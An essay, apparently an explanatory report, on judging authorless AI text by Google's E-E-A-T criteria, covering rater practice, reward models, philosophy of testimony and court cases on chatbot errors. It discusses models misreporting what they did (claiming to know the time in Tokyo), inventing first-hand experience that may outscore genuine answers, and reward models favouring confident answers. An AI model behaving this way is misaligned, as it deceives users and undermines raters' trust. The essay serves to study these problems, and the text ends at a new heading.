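# Judging AI-written text by experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust when it has no author

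## How search raters judge experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust

Google asks its search raters to look for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust (E-E-A-T) in a web page and in whoever made it. The raters are contractors who score samples of search results using a public manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), better known as the rater guidelines. Much of what they look for is source evidence, which is evidence about who produced a text, such as credentials, reputation and past record. They also use text evidence, which a reader can get from the text alone.

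A language model's answer has no accountable writer, credentials or personal history, so a judge lacks most of the evidence about its source and has to rely on the text. Surface cues such as a confident tone, technical vocabulary or references can make the text look expert whether or not it is right. Arguably, judges of such text therefore reward the appearance of expertise. Whether that follows depends partly on how the four criteria work in the setting Google wrote them for, where raters can normally look up the author.

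### Who the raters are and what they rate

About 16,000 people worked as search raters in November 2023, according to Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a short public overview of the programme. Roughly 7,000 were in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia-Pacific and 1,000 in Latin America, and together they spoke more than 80 languages. External vendors employ the raters, who must pass a test on the guidelines. They represent ordinary searchers in their own language and region, so Google tells them to keep their personal opinions, religious beliefs and politics out of the ratings.

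Raters are not subject experts. If a query is too specialised, they can release the task and give "lack expertise" as the reason. One of Google's examples is a query about patterns of cortisol secretion. Raters cannot check most medical or financial claims from their own knowledge, which probably explains much of the manual's focus on who wrote a page.

For a typical job, Google assigns a sample of a few hundred searches to a group of raters. In a side-by-side experiment, each rater sees two sets of results for the same search, one with a proposed change to the ranking software and one without, and reports which set is better and why. Raters also give individual results two ratings. Needs Met measures how useful a result is for a particular search. Page Quality measures how well the page achieves its purpose, and raters consider E-E-A-T when they assign it.

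For a Page Quality rating, the rater receives a web address and a grid for recording observations. Google divides the work into three steps. The rater first establishes the page's purpose, and gives the page the lowest grade if that purpose is harmful or if the page deceives people about it. The rater then checks whether the page could harm people, is untrustworthy or is spam, and any page that meets one of these criteria also gets the lowest grade. If the page passes both checks, the rater judges how well it achieves its purpose. The scale has five named grades (Lowest, Low, Medium, High and Highest) with a half-step between each adjacent pair, making nine positions. Raters judge each page against its own purpose, so an encyclopedia article does not automatically rate higher than a humour page. Google also expects less of a small hobby site than of a large corporate one.

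E-E-A-T is one of several factors in that last judgement. Another is the quality of the main content, the part of the page that directly serves its purpose. Google breaks this quality down into effort, originality, talent or skill, and, for informational pages, accuracy. The rater also weighs the information the site gives about itself and the reputation of the site and its creators. These factors overlap by design. For example, a factual error the rater notices in the main content lowers trust, and a credential found during reputation research raises it.

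People could never rate every page on the web, so Google uses their ratings to measure its ranking systems. No single rating moves a page up or down in the search results. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, describes the calculation using court testimony from Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search. Google pools ratings for each query and then across a sample of queries to produce a score from 0 to 100 called information satisfaction. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia would lower the score by about half a point, so the differences that engineers look for must often be small fractions of a point. In 2023, Google ran 124,942 side-by-side experiments, along with other tests, and launched 4,781 changes to search.

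Google (2023) told site owners that ratings "don't directly influence ranking", but the 2023 overview also listed a second use for them, as positive and negative examples for improving the systems. More detail emerged in September 2025 from Judge Amit Mehta's ruling on remedies in the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. One of the ranking models at issue, RankEmbed BERT, is trained on 70 days of search logs and the scores of human raters, as the trade news sites Search Engine Roundtable and PPC Land both reported. A rater's score does not set the rank of the page being rated. But a model trained on many such scores may affect the rank of pages that no rater has opened, and could reproduce any systematic mistake that raters make.

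### The four qualities

Google defines trust as the extent to which a page is "accurate, honest, safe, and reliable". How much trust a page needs depends on its purpose. An online shop needs secure payment and dependable customer service. A product review should be honest and help people decide what to buy rather than try to sell them the product. A light-hearted social media post may need very little trust.

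Experience is the extent to which the content creator has the first-hand or life experience that the topic calls for. As an example, Google asks raters whether they would trust a product review from someone who has used the product or from someone who has not. Expertise is the extent to which the creator has the necessary knowledge or skill. Google compares advice on rewiring a house from a skilled electrician with advice from an antique-home enthusiast who knows nothing about wiring. The enthusiast may have lived in old houses for decades and write about them well, but that does not make the wiring advice safe to follow.

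Authoritativeness is the extent to which people know the creator or website as a go-to source for the topic. Most topics have no single official source, but some do. A government's passport page is the authority on renewing a passport, and even a local shop's social media profile is the authority on what the shop has on sale today. Experience, expertise and authoritativeness overlap, since years of first-hand experience can become expertise. The mix a page needs depends on its topic.

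Google puts trust at the centre because experience, expertise and authoritativeness can all serve as evidence that a page deserves it. An untrustworthy page has low E-E-A-T however strong the other three qualities are. Google's example is a financial scam by a highly experienced and expert scammer whom others regard as the go-to person for running scams. A conflict of interest can also reduce trust in an expert source. A manufacturer knows its product better than any customer does, but its praise of the product deserves less trust than a customer's. Some grounds for trust are separate from the other three qualities, such as the customer service information on a shop's site.

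The definitions also differ in what they describe. Experience and expertise describe the content creator, authoritativeness describes the creator or the website, and trust describes the page. Google's 2023 overview also applies authoritativeness to the main content, but the first three definitions generally need someone or something behind the text. Trust, which Google cares about most, can in principle apply to a page whatever its origin, since a rater could find the page accurate and safe without learning who wrote it. In practice, this can be very hard for a non-expert rater to judge without relying on the source.

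### High-stakes topics

Google sets a much higher bar for pages on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, where bad information could harm people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Some of these topics, such as self-harm and violent extremism, are dangerous in themselves. Others become dangerous when the information is wrong, and Google's examples include the symptoms of a heart attack, how to invest money, what to do in an earthquake and who can vote. The harm can fall on the reader, on people the reader affects, or on whole groups. The 2025 edition sorts the topics into four categories: health or safety; financial security; government, civics and society; and other topics.

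Whether a topic is high-stakes is a matter of degree. Evacuation routes for a tsunami clearly are, the winners of music awards clearly are not, and a weather forecast falls somewhere between. Google gives raters two tests for doubtful cases. A topic is probably high-stakes if a careful person would seek out experts or highly trusted sources to prevent harm, and probably not if most people would be content to ask their friends. By these tests, when to go to the emergency room is clearly high-stakes, while how often to replace a toothbrush probably is not.

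On high-stakes topics, Google distinguishes sharing experience, which people without professional training can do well, from giving advice. A forum page where people describe coping with liver cancer treatment can earn high E-E-A-T, but a comparison of the treatment options, with life expectancy under each, should come from experts. Someone who struggled to sleep in the last months of pregnancy can suggest how to arrange the pillows, but should leave the question of which sleep medications are safe to people with medical training. Personal accounts must also be trustworthy, safe and consistent with well-established expert consensus, so raters have to check them against that consensus even when first-hand experience is what makes the page valuable.

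### Three kinds of evidence

In section 3.4 of the guidelines, Google names three kinds of evidence and asks raters to use one or more of them to assess E-E-A-T.

The easiest evidence to find is what the website or its creators say about themselves, on an "About us" page or a profile. It is also the easiest to fake, and Google treats it only as a starting point. If it conflicts with what reputable independent sources say, the rater should believe those sources.

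Raters also consider what others say about the site or its creator, and the guidelines give their most practical detail on this kind of evidence. Google shows raters how to search for a company while excluding its own pages, and asks them to look for news articles, independent reviews, expert recommendations and awards. Traffic figures do not count. For an individual professional, useful signs include degrees, citations, expert co-authors and employment history. Reputation is specific to a subject, so a site that people love for its funny videos may be a poor source on money. On high-stakes topics, raters should rely on the opinions of experts in the field.

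Raters must do this research for every Page Quality task because, Google says, content "may look great on the surface" while research exposes a scam or fraud behind it. In one worked example, a site selling children's jungle gyms looks like a good shop, but a search outside the site turns up a very low score on a business review site, a news report of financial fraud, and many accounts from customers who sent money and received nothing. Even a careful reading of the shop's own pages would not have revealed this. Google also warns about harmful pages that copy the look of scientific papers or encyclopedia entries.

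Google has described a similar limit in its own software. According to its 2023 overview, its ranking systems often cannot determine "from the words or images alone" whether something is exaggerated or incorrect, so they rely on signals such as how many good pages link to a page. However, a line from the antitrust ruling, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, says that most of Google's quality signal comes from the webpage itself. Both statements can be true, because software can detect features that tend to go with reliable pages without being able to check any claim on them. Neither statement settles whether the software responds to quality or to the usual look of quality.

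The last kind of evidence in section 3.4 is what is visible on the page, including the main content itself. Google's example is a video of someone styling hair. A viewer may be able to tell that the person is an expert by watching them work and by reading the comments, where other viewers often point out skill or the lack of it. The stylist doesn't need a diploma or press coverage, and the rater doesn't need to know the stylist's name. People who write about search often treat E-E-A-T as a matter of reputation and credentials, and Google has at times encouraged them. It once explained the older, three-part version with the example of a health site whose content comes from doctors and whose publisher is a medical institution.

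This does qualify the common claim, though I would not lean on the example too heavily.

A hair-styling video demonstrates skill because viewers can see the result. Written advice about wiring only describes what to do, and a reader who knows nothing about wiring cannot tell whether it would work. The comments under the video are testimony from other people, even though they appear on the same page. Google claims only that skill may be clear from the content for some types of pages.

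Other passages give more weight to evidence from the text. A lack of reputation does not count against a small website or an ordinary person, but Google asks raters in that case to pay extra attention to everything else, especially on high-stakes topics. A page with harmfully misleading information gets the lowest grade even if a university or government agency published it, and raters should research important claims as far as the time for the task allows. Raters can therefore always give a page a low grade because of its content, but can only sometimes treat the content as evidence in its creator's favor.

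### How the guidelines have changed

Google at first kept the guidelines confidential. According to Rijo, copies leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and Google released a 43-page abridgement in 2013 and the full 160-page text in November 2015. Google added the original three-part version, E-A-T, to the guidelines in 2013 or 2014; accounts differ on which revision.

A larger revision followed on July 20, 2018, according to Search Engine Roundtable's list of updates. Rijo describes it as a rewrite that built much of the language about quality around E-A-T. In the same revision, Google extended reputation research from websites to the individual creators of their content. On December 15, 2022, Google added "experience", the second E, and placed trust at the centre. Adding experience formally recognised people who know a subject from living through it but have no credentials. In March 2024, Google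 gave evidence in the text a larger role by making significant factual inaccuracies a mark of an untrustworthy page.

Google added a definition of generative AI to its rater guidelines in the edition of January 23, 2025, which grew from 170 pages to 181, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025). The list of definitions in Google's *General Guidelines* (2024) has no entry for the term. The new entry neutrally describes generative AI as a helpful tool that people can also misuse. Google was stricter elsewhere, and raters can now give the lowest grade to main content that someone produced with automated tools and little added value. Under the current text, invented author profiles on AI-generated pages also count as deception.

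The September 11, 2025 edition revised the definitions of high-stakes topics and added examples for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Google called it a "minor update", according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. It still appears to be the latest edition. Rijo gave it as the current one on October 2, 2026, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* does not list the rater guidelines among the pages about ranking that Google published or revised in late November 2026.

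Google revised its advice to site owners in October 2026. Its help page on helpful content now describes the quality of the main content as one of the most critical factors "beyond E-E-A-T", and lists effort, originality, talent or skill, and accuracy, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*. The 2025 rater guidelines already included these four attributes, so the revision mostly passes on to publishers what Google had been telling raters. It adds the example that using generative AI to produce large amounts of text without oversight or curation represents little or no effort. Search Engine Journal's *Google Changed Its Helpful Content Guidelines To Emphasize Good 'Main Content'* reports that Google also added a warning against fake personas and misleading bylines.

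The new emphasis on main content is a move towards judging originality and accuracy from the text itself, but this doesn't extend to effort. Google defines effort by how much human work went into the content or the systems behind it. A reader can sometimes guess this from the finished text, but two identical paragraphs could have taken very different amounts of work to produce.

### How people rate the answers of language models

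Developers of language models also rely on raters, who compare answers instead of pages. Usually a rater reads a question and two answers, then records which answer is better as a preference label. Developers use these labels to evaluate models, by counting how often one model's answers beat another's, and to train them. For training, they commonly fit a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and predicts how well raters will like the answer as a single number, r. In the standard formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. They can then train the language model to produce answers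 that score highly. The formula doesn't distinguish a preference for correct answers from a preference for confident ones, so if raters favour confidence, confident answers will tend to score higher.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an automated judge instead, a language model that receives the question, one or more answers and some written criteria, and returns a score or a choice. Developers usually check such a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people on the same answers. Agreement is evidence that the judge shares people's judgements, but much weaker evidence that those judgements are right. Google's search raters must look up the people behind a page, even when they have no doubts about it. Human and automated judges of model answers may know which company built each model, but they have no writer whose degrees, career or experience they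 could look up. A person comparing two answers can still check the claims against other sources, if they have the time and know enough to recognise which claims need checking.

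## What an author supplies and what is missing without one

An author supplies several things to a reader. A chatbot's answer, which people often say has no author, can lack some of these and still have others.

### Four functions of an author

An author supplies the knowledge behind the words. A nurse who writes about changing a dressing has changed many of them, and her advice is sound because of what she learned by doing it. By publishing the advice as true, she also vouches for it, so readers rely on her honesty and care as well as her knowledge. If the advice is wrong, readers need a responsible party to correct the text or, in serious cases, pay compensation. Knowing who she is also lets readers check whether her earlier advice was good.

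When an expert signs an article, one person does all of this, so the functions are easy to confuse, especially vouching for the content and answering for its errors. A friend who recommends a mechanic vouches for him but won't pay for a botched repair. An employer may have to pay for something an employee told a customer, even if no manager ever heard it.

The table shows who performs each function for five kinds of text that carry no writer's name, or a name other than the writer's.

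| Text | Knowledge behind the words | Who vouches | Who answers for errors | Identity linking it to other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous forum post | The poster's, if any | The poster, at little personal cost | Hardly anyone, though moderators can delete it | The username, if the poster keeps it |
| Wikipedia article | Many editors' and their sources' | Nobody for the article as a whole | Editors, who can correct it | An account for each edit |
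| Unsigned editorial | The editorial board's | The newspaper | The newspaper | The newspaper's name |
| Ghostwritten book | Usually the named author's | The named author | The named author and the publisher | The named author's name |
| Chatbot answer | Disputed | Usually nobody who has read it | Possibly the company that offers it | The product's name and version |

An unsigned editorial lacks nothing that an author supplies. Google recognises this in its rater guidelines, where a content creator can be a person, a company or an institution, and an editorial board is one of the examples. Google also accepts an alias to identify the creator on forums and social media. A forum poster who has used one alias for ten years has an identity that readers can check, even if nobody knows the person's legal name.

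The person named on the cover of a ghostwritten book did not write its sentences. Readers usually lose little by this, because that person told the story, approved the text and will take the blame for it. Readers would lose more if that person had not read the book before it was published.

Of the human texts in the table, a Wikipedia article is probably the closest to a chatbot's answer. Both combine claims from many sources, and nobody vouches for the whole. However, a reader can open the article's history and find which account added a sentence, when, and based on what source. A person normally read that sentence and decided it belonged there. A chatbot's answer appears under a product name, but there may be no person who made that decision about any of its sentences.

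### Who could be the author of a model's answer

Five parties have some claim to be the author: the model, the company that developed it, the user who wrote the prompt, whoever publishes the answer, and the sources the answer cites.

The model produced the words. If it reliably gives correct answers about tax law, something in it serves the same function as a tax adviser's knowledge, whether or not we should call it knowledge. But it has no money or legal standing, so it can't be held liable for an error. Philosophers disagree about whether it can vouch for anything.

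The developer chose the training data and shaped how the model responds. The developer can vouch for the system in general, as a car maker vouches for a design, but nobody at the company has read the particular answer. It can take responsibility for errors, and its name links the answer to others from the same system, though how much reputation a developer or a model can have is a separate question.

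Whether a user can act as the author depends on what they know and what they do with the output. A doctor who pastes in her own notes and asks for a clearer version knows the subject, can check the result and can put her name to it. She can perform all four functions, and the model is roughly a ghostwriter. Someone who asks about a symptom because they don't know what it means can perform almost none of them. The same software can therefore produce text with an author and text without one.

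A publisher can fill an author's role by checking a text and taking responsibility for it. When a small business hires a professional to build its website, Google treats the business as ultimately responsible for the content. A company that puts a chatbot on its site seems to be in a similar position, except that it can't read each answer before the customer does.

The cited sources often contain the knowledge, and their authors may vouch for what they wrote, but not for a model's summary of it. In a case decided by the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), someone had searched Google in January 2026 for a publishing house and the German word for a scam. According to the publisher, the AI Overview began with "yes", described subscription traps and frequent changes of name, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. It cited a law firm's warning article, but the publisher argued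 that the overview had mixed in information about unrelated companies. If so, a lawyer who had accurately warned about one of those companies would not have vouched for the same warning about the publisher.

Readers could discover such a mismatch by opening the source, but few do. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* cites a Pew Research finding that users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of the searches that showed a summary.

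So of the candidates, only the expert user who checks the output performs all four functions. This matters for accuracy as well as for blame. The writer of a signed article usually knows whether a sentence is right and will suffer if it is wrong, so she has the ability and the motive to fix it. A chatbot company may have the motive, but it usually can't tell which of its many answers need fixing.

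### Whether a machine can assert or testify

Philosophers use "testimony" for any case in which a person learns something by being told it, from evidence in court to a stranger's directions. The standard view is that only humans can testify. The dispute over whether machines can too depends largely on an older dispute about why being told something is a reason to believe it.

On assurance views, such as the one Richard Moran defended in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth and offers you that responsibility as a reason to believe it. If you see a colleague's wet umbrella and conclude that it is raining, you are relying on evidence, and she has promised you nothing. But if she tells you it is raining when she knows it isn't, she has wronged you. On this view, a text that nobody stands behind can be evidence but not testimony.

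On reliability views, the reason to believe a statement comes from how dependably such statements are true. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey described a teacher who believes in creationism but gives her class an accurate lesson on evolution, as her job requires. Lackey argued that the pupils can gain knowledge from the lesson even though the teacher doesn't believe it and so lacks that knowledge herself. If she is right that reliable statements can pass on knowledge the speaker lacks, people might also gain knowledge from a machine's reliable statements.

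Several philosophers have looked for a position between these views. Philip Nickel, in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), argued that language-generating systems can author original messages, and that law or convention can assign responsibility for those messages to someone else, as when a person speaks through a proxy. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, in *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), likewise proposed that artificial speakers can act as proxies for the people who create them. The idea of a proxy fits a recorded train announcement very well, since the railway decided in advance what passengers would hear. It fits a language model less well, because the developers have not decided what the model will tell a particular user and would disown some of its answers if they read them.

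Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, used the notion of quasi-testimony, according to which devices can assert or testify under some conditions even though they differ from people in important ways. Two of the paper's four differences no longer describe chatbots well. One was that machine assertion is never imaginative or playful, but chatbots now write fiction on request. The other was that it is scripted in advance and restricted to the contexts that programmers planned for, but chatbots now change subject in the middle of a conversation.

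Ori Freiman has since moved further from the traditional categories. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) rejected the idea that such beliefs rest on testimony and proposed "technology-based" belief as a separate category alongside testimony-based and instrument-based belief. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) added that devices that can converse in ordinary language challenge theories that assume a human speaker.

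Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, take nearly the opposite view. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Machines are not moral agents, so they can't be responsible for their outputs.
2. Giving testimony requires someone who is responsible for the claim.
3. A machine's "assertions" can therefore justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

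They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing to defend it if challenged. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted. Any scheme that simply names a human "author" for each machine-written text runs this risk.

Recent replies dispute the second step. In the student paper *Can Machines Testify?*, Cummins (2026) argues that the structure of testimony does not require human-centred conditions, which instead reflect intuitive bias. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* is more cautious and treats AI testimony only as an analogy of the kind scientists use. On this view, readers can use the language of testimony for a chatbot when it helps them reason, without believing that the chatbot really testifies.

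Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion looks too strong, though they seem to be right that something is missing from a chatbot's answer. A thermometer that has been correct for years can justify a belief about the temperature even if its manufacturer no longer exists and nobody accepts responsibility for the reading. A model that was right often enough on some kind of question could justify beliefs in the same way. They might reply that a thermometer only gives readings, while a user who challenges a chatbot's explanation is asking for reasons. That reply has some force when the user needs to understand or contest an answer, but less when the user only needs it to be correct.

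An assurance view requires someone judging a single answer to know who stands behind it, while a reliability view requires them to know how often answers of this kind are right. The judge can't learn either of these from the text of the answer, so deciding that machines can testify would not provide the missing evidence.

### Google's rules for missing and invented authors

Google tolerates some of these losses much more than others. Raters can still judge a text without a link to other texts, since a lack of reputation doesn't count against small sites or ordinary people. Google also accepts that some creators have a legitimate reason to stay anonymous.

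A lack of information about who is responsible is more serious. On a high-stakes page, or any other page that needs a high level of trust, having no such information at all can justify the lowest grade by itself. Google's example is a page about dry socket, a painful condition that can follow a tooth extraction. The site has no contact information and names neither an owner nor an author. Google doesn't point to any error in the dental advice. Its concern is partly practical, since scams and malicious downloads typically have no information about who runs them, or fake information, "to prevent recourse by people who are harmed".

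Inventing an author counts as deception, so it always brings the lowest grade. Google added false professional credentials, which bear on expertise, to its examples of deception at the same time, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Updated Raters Guidelines Target Fake EEAT Content*. An article under an invented name can therefore get a worse grade than the same article with no name. This seems reasonable, because a reader who sees no author at least knows that one kind of evidence is missing, but may stop looking for it if given a convincing fictitious one.

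These rules are about web pages, but most apply fairly easily to chatbots. A chatbot from a well-known company is unlike the dental site, because users know, or can easily find out, who runs it, and the company doesn't normally claim that a person wrote its answers. The comparison with a parenting site in Google's list of examples is harder.

The page is an article about moving babies from breast milk to whole milk. At the bottom, the site's owner promises parents "the information they need in order to make informed decisions". In the terms of use, however, the owner says that an AI language model may have partly generated "some articles", that the site published them for research, and that they are for AI enthusiasts, not the general public. The owner accepts no liability for other uses and recommends that readers verify the information and consult professionals. Google tells raters to give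 the page the lowest grade because it deceives parents about its purpose and because the terms don't indicate which articles the warning applies to, so a reader can't trust this one.

A chatbot's notice that it "can make mistakes" avoids the first problem. The notice is normally visible near the answer, and the company doesn't offer the product to the public on one page and say on another that it isn't meant for them. The notice also clearly applies to every answer.

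The second problem partly remains. The same notice appears under every answer, whether a correct multiplication or an invented court case, so it does not help users decide which answers are wrong. The advice to check important information also resembles the parenting site's advice to verify everything, and many people consult a chatbot because they lack the time or knowledge to check. The notice is probably best understood as the company's honest refusal to vouch for the answer. It is fairer to readers than the parenting site's hidden terms, but it gives them no more reason to believe the answer. It also leaves open whether a company that refuses to vouch for an answer can avoid paying for the damage it does.

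### Legal responsibility for model statements

The best-known decision is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), on a small claim in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot in November 2022 while booking flights after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot.

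Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost money as a result. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

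Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether an employee had written the reply in advance or software had generated it. Rivers could decide who was responsible for the error without determining who had written the reply. The decision doesn't bind courts in England, but Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that they will take a similar approach under existing negligence and misrepresentation law. It describes which warnings or disclaimers will be effective as unsettled.

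German courts have gone further and considered whose statement a generated answer is. In the case about the publishing house, decided on 28 May 2026, the Munich court ordered Google to stop spreading most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The headnotes to LG München I describe AI Overviews as the operator's own content and not as search results, so Google could not use the protections that European law gives to companies that host or index other people's material. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists the court's reasons: the overviews use their own words, they contain claims found in no source, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, observed that the theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

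Google had also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses* reports that the court rejected both arguments and found that nothing had indicated to readers that the content was unreliable. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* reports that the court also reasoned that having to check every answer would make the summaries pointless. A general warning such as the "can make mistakes" notice is therefore a weak defence if people use a product to avoid reading the sources.

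The Regional Court of Aachen adopted the Munich reasoning on 24 September 2026, Search Engine Journal reported. When people searched for why a local doctor had left his post, Google's AI Mode had answered with a serious criminal allegation. The criminal proceedings were real, but they involved another former university professor. The doctor sent Google a detailed explanation in August, and Google told him in September it would take no action. The court thought Google could have found the mistake by comparing the answer with the source sites. It issued the order without hearing from Google, so the company can still challenge it.

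A Berlin court took the opposite view in June 2026, in a trademark dispute over AI Overviews that named a perfume company's brands next to links to cheaper imitations. It treated the overview as a new format of search result and found no infringement. The facts of the cases make the decisions easier to reconcile, since the Berlin overview accurately repeated what other sites had published, while the overviews in Munich and Aachen contained connections that no source had made. But the courts described the same product in incompatible ways, and no higher court has resolved the conflict. Google announced an appeal in the Munich case and then reportedly settled.

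The American cases have so far given claimants less. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of AI defamation disputes, summarises their status in mid-November 2026. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that the journalist had not believed the claim, that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact, and that Walters had shown neither negligence nor harm. The court also gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings that it could make mistakes. Such warnings may therefore help a company more in Georgia than in Munich, although the journalist had the complaint and could easily check the summary against it, which most users of a search summary would not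 do.

Other American cases have not produced a ruling on the main question. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025 over statements by its chatbot. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over an AI Overview that wrongly described it as a target of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, and claimed $24.7 million in damage. A federal court returned the case to state court in January 2026 because Google had moved it too late. According to Search Engine Journal, no court has squarely decided whether Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content, covers text that a model writes.

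Starbuck has also sued Google. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that the company failed in July to have the case ended early, but the judge has not decided whether it is liable. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This test depends on someone's state of mind, but a generated sentence may reach a user before anyone has formed a view of it. The Munich and Aachen courts could avoid this difficulty because a German injunction against a false statement doesn't require proof of fault. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) describes Starbuck's suit as raising a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice, which relies on incriminating statements about Google that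 its chatbot allegedly produced.

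## Experience: first-hand knowledge and its imitation

A language model has never been ill, raised a child or owned a pushchair, so on many topics it seems to fail Google's test of first-hand or life experience. But people often benefit from other people's experience, and some software can now use what it writes about.

On the forum for people coping with liver cancer, patients share their experience but leave advice on treatment to experts. Google makes the same distinction for money. Someone who has used a retirement savings service can review it, but advice on how much to save and what to invest in should come from an expert. A non-expert can make a funny video about the frustration of doing taxes, but shouldn't explain how to fill in the forms. Google also notes that people turn to each other for comfort and inspiration, which facts from an expert may not provide.

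First-hand experience matters in these cases for two reasons. The review of the savings service is useful as evidence, because the reviewer has made a withdrawal and knows how long it took. Other people can pass that fact on with little loss, and a model might be able to as well. The cancer forum also offers company. A patient there wants to hear from someone in the same position, and even an accurate account would disappoint them if it came from a person who had never been ill. A model can't offer that company, because it has never been ill either.

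### Having, reporting, summarising and inventing an experience

Someone who writes about an experience may have had it, reported another person's, summarised many people's, or made it up.

A model can report one person's experience if it has access to what that person wrote. The answer should identify the reviewer, give the date and link to the original, so that readers can check a claim such as "one owner wrote in March that the catch sticks". A model can also summarise hundreds of reviews, more than most people would read. The answer should then state how many reviews there were, where they came from and how the model chose them. Even a faithful summary can mislead if the reviews are faulty or fake. Google warns raters that anyone can write a customer review, including the website's owner or someone hired to do so.

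A model can easily invent an experience, and this is often harmless. A short story or a sample review for a training course only needs to be labeled as invented, but without that label it can be deceptive. Google's examples of deception include a page that recommends a product based on personal, independent testing that never happened.

That leaves having the experience. A chatbot has not folded a pushchair, whether or not models have any inner experience. For things a model can do when connected to other software, the right label would be a record of what it did.

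All these labels are accurate only if the model did what they describe. A model can write "based on 200 reviews" without having read any. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives a small example from October 2024. A user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answered that it was 3:47 PM. When the user questioned this, the model replied that it had no access to real-time data. Its first answer had reported an observation it had not made. A label is therefore much more useful if it links to something the reader can open.

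### Three answers about a pushchair

Suppose a parent asks whether a particular pushchair is easy to fold. An owner replies, "Stiff at first, ok now. Take the cup holder off or it jams." A model that has read a shop's online reviews replies that, of the 52 owners who mentioned folding, 41 found it easy and 11 complained about the catch. Another model replies, "I found it easy. I can fold it with one hand while I'm holding my daughter, and it fits in the boot of our small car."

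A rater who sees only the text might give each answer up to two points on each of three criteria: signs of first-hand use, directness, and clear, pleasant writing. The owner's answer could get two, one and one, for a total of four. The summary could get zero, two and one, for a total of three. The invented answer could easily get full marks and win with six. These scores are made up, but a careful rater could give them, because folding a pushchair with one hand while holding a child is the kind of detail that should count if it happened.

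Better instructions for reading the text would not solve this. The owner can only mention what happened to her, and she may not write much, while the inventing model can include whatever detail best suits the question. It could produce the owner's answer word for word, and a rater who saw only the text would have to give both the same score. A rater who knew where the answers came from would probably rank the third one last, and the parent would learn about the cup holder.

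Some evidence suggests that people don't generally prefer answers that invent experience. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measures how human-like an answer's tone is by comparing the probability a small language model assigns to the text after "he said" or "she said" with the probability it assigns after "it said". Across five sets of preference data, the answers people preferred had a less human-like tone on average. In PRISM, a dataset from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, the difference was about 4%. In one pair from another dataset, the question was "how old are you?", and people preferred an answer in which the model described itself as an AI without a physical form to the answer "i am 30 years old". Greetings were an exception, and people preferred slightly more human-like ones.

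The effect is small, and in a follow-up with 500 prompts Cheng and colleagues found no significant preference between a model they had trained to sound less human and the original. Their measure also captures tone, so it can't distinguish a true first-person statement from a false one. More importantly, most of the data came from people who knew they were comparing models, so a chatbot's claim to be 30 would be obviously false to them. The pushchair rater isn't told that a model wrote the text, and an owner could easily make the same claim. Telling raters that a model wrote the answer may remove much of the advantage of an invented experience, though this study did not test that directly.

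### Meta's chatbot in a parents' group

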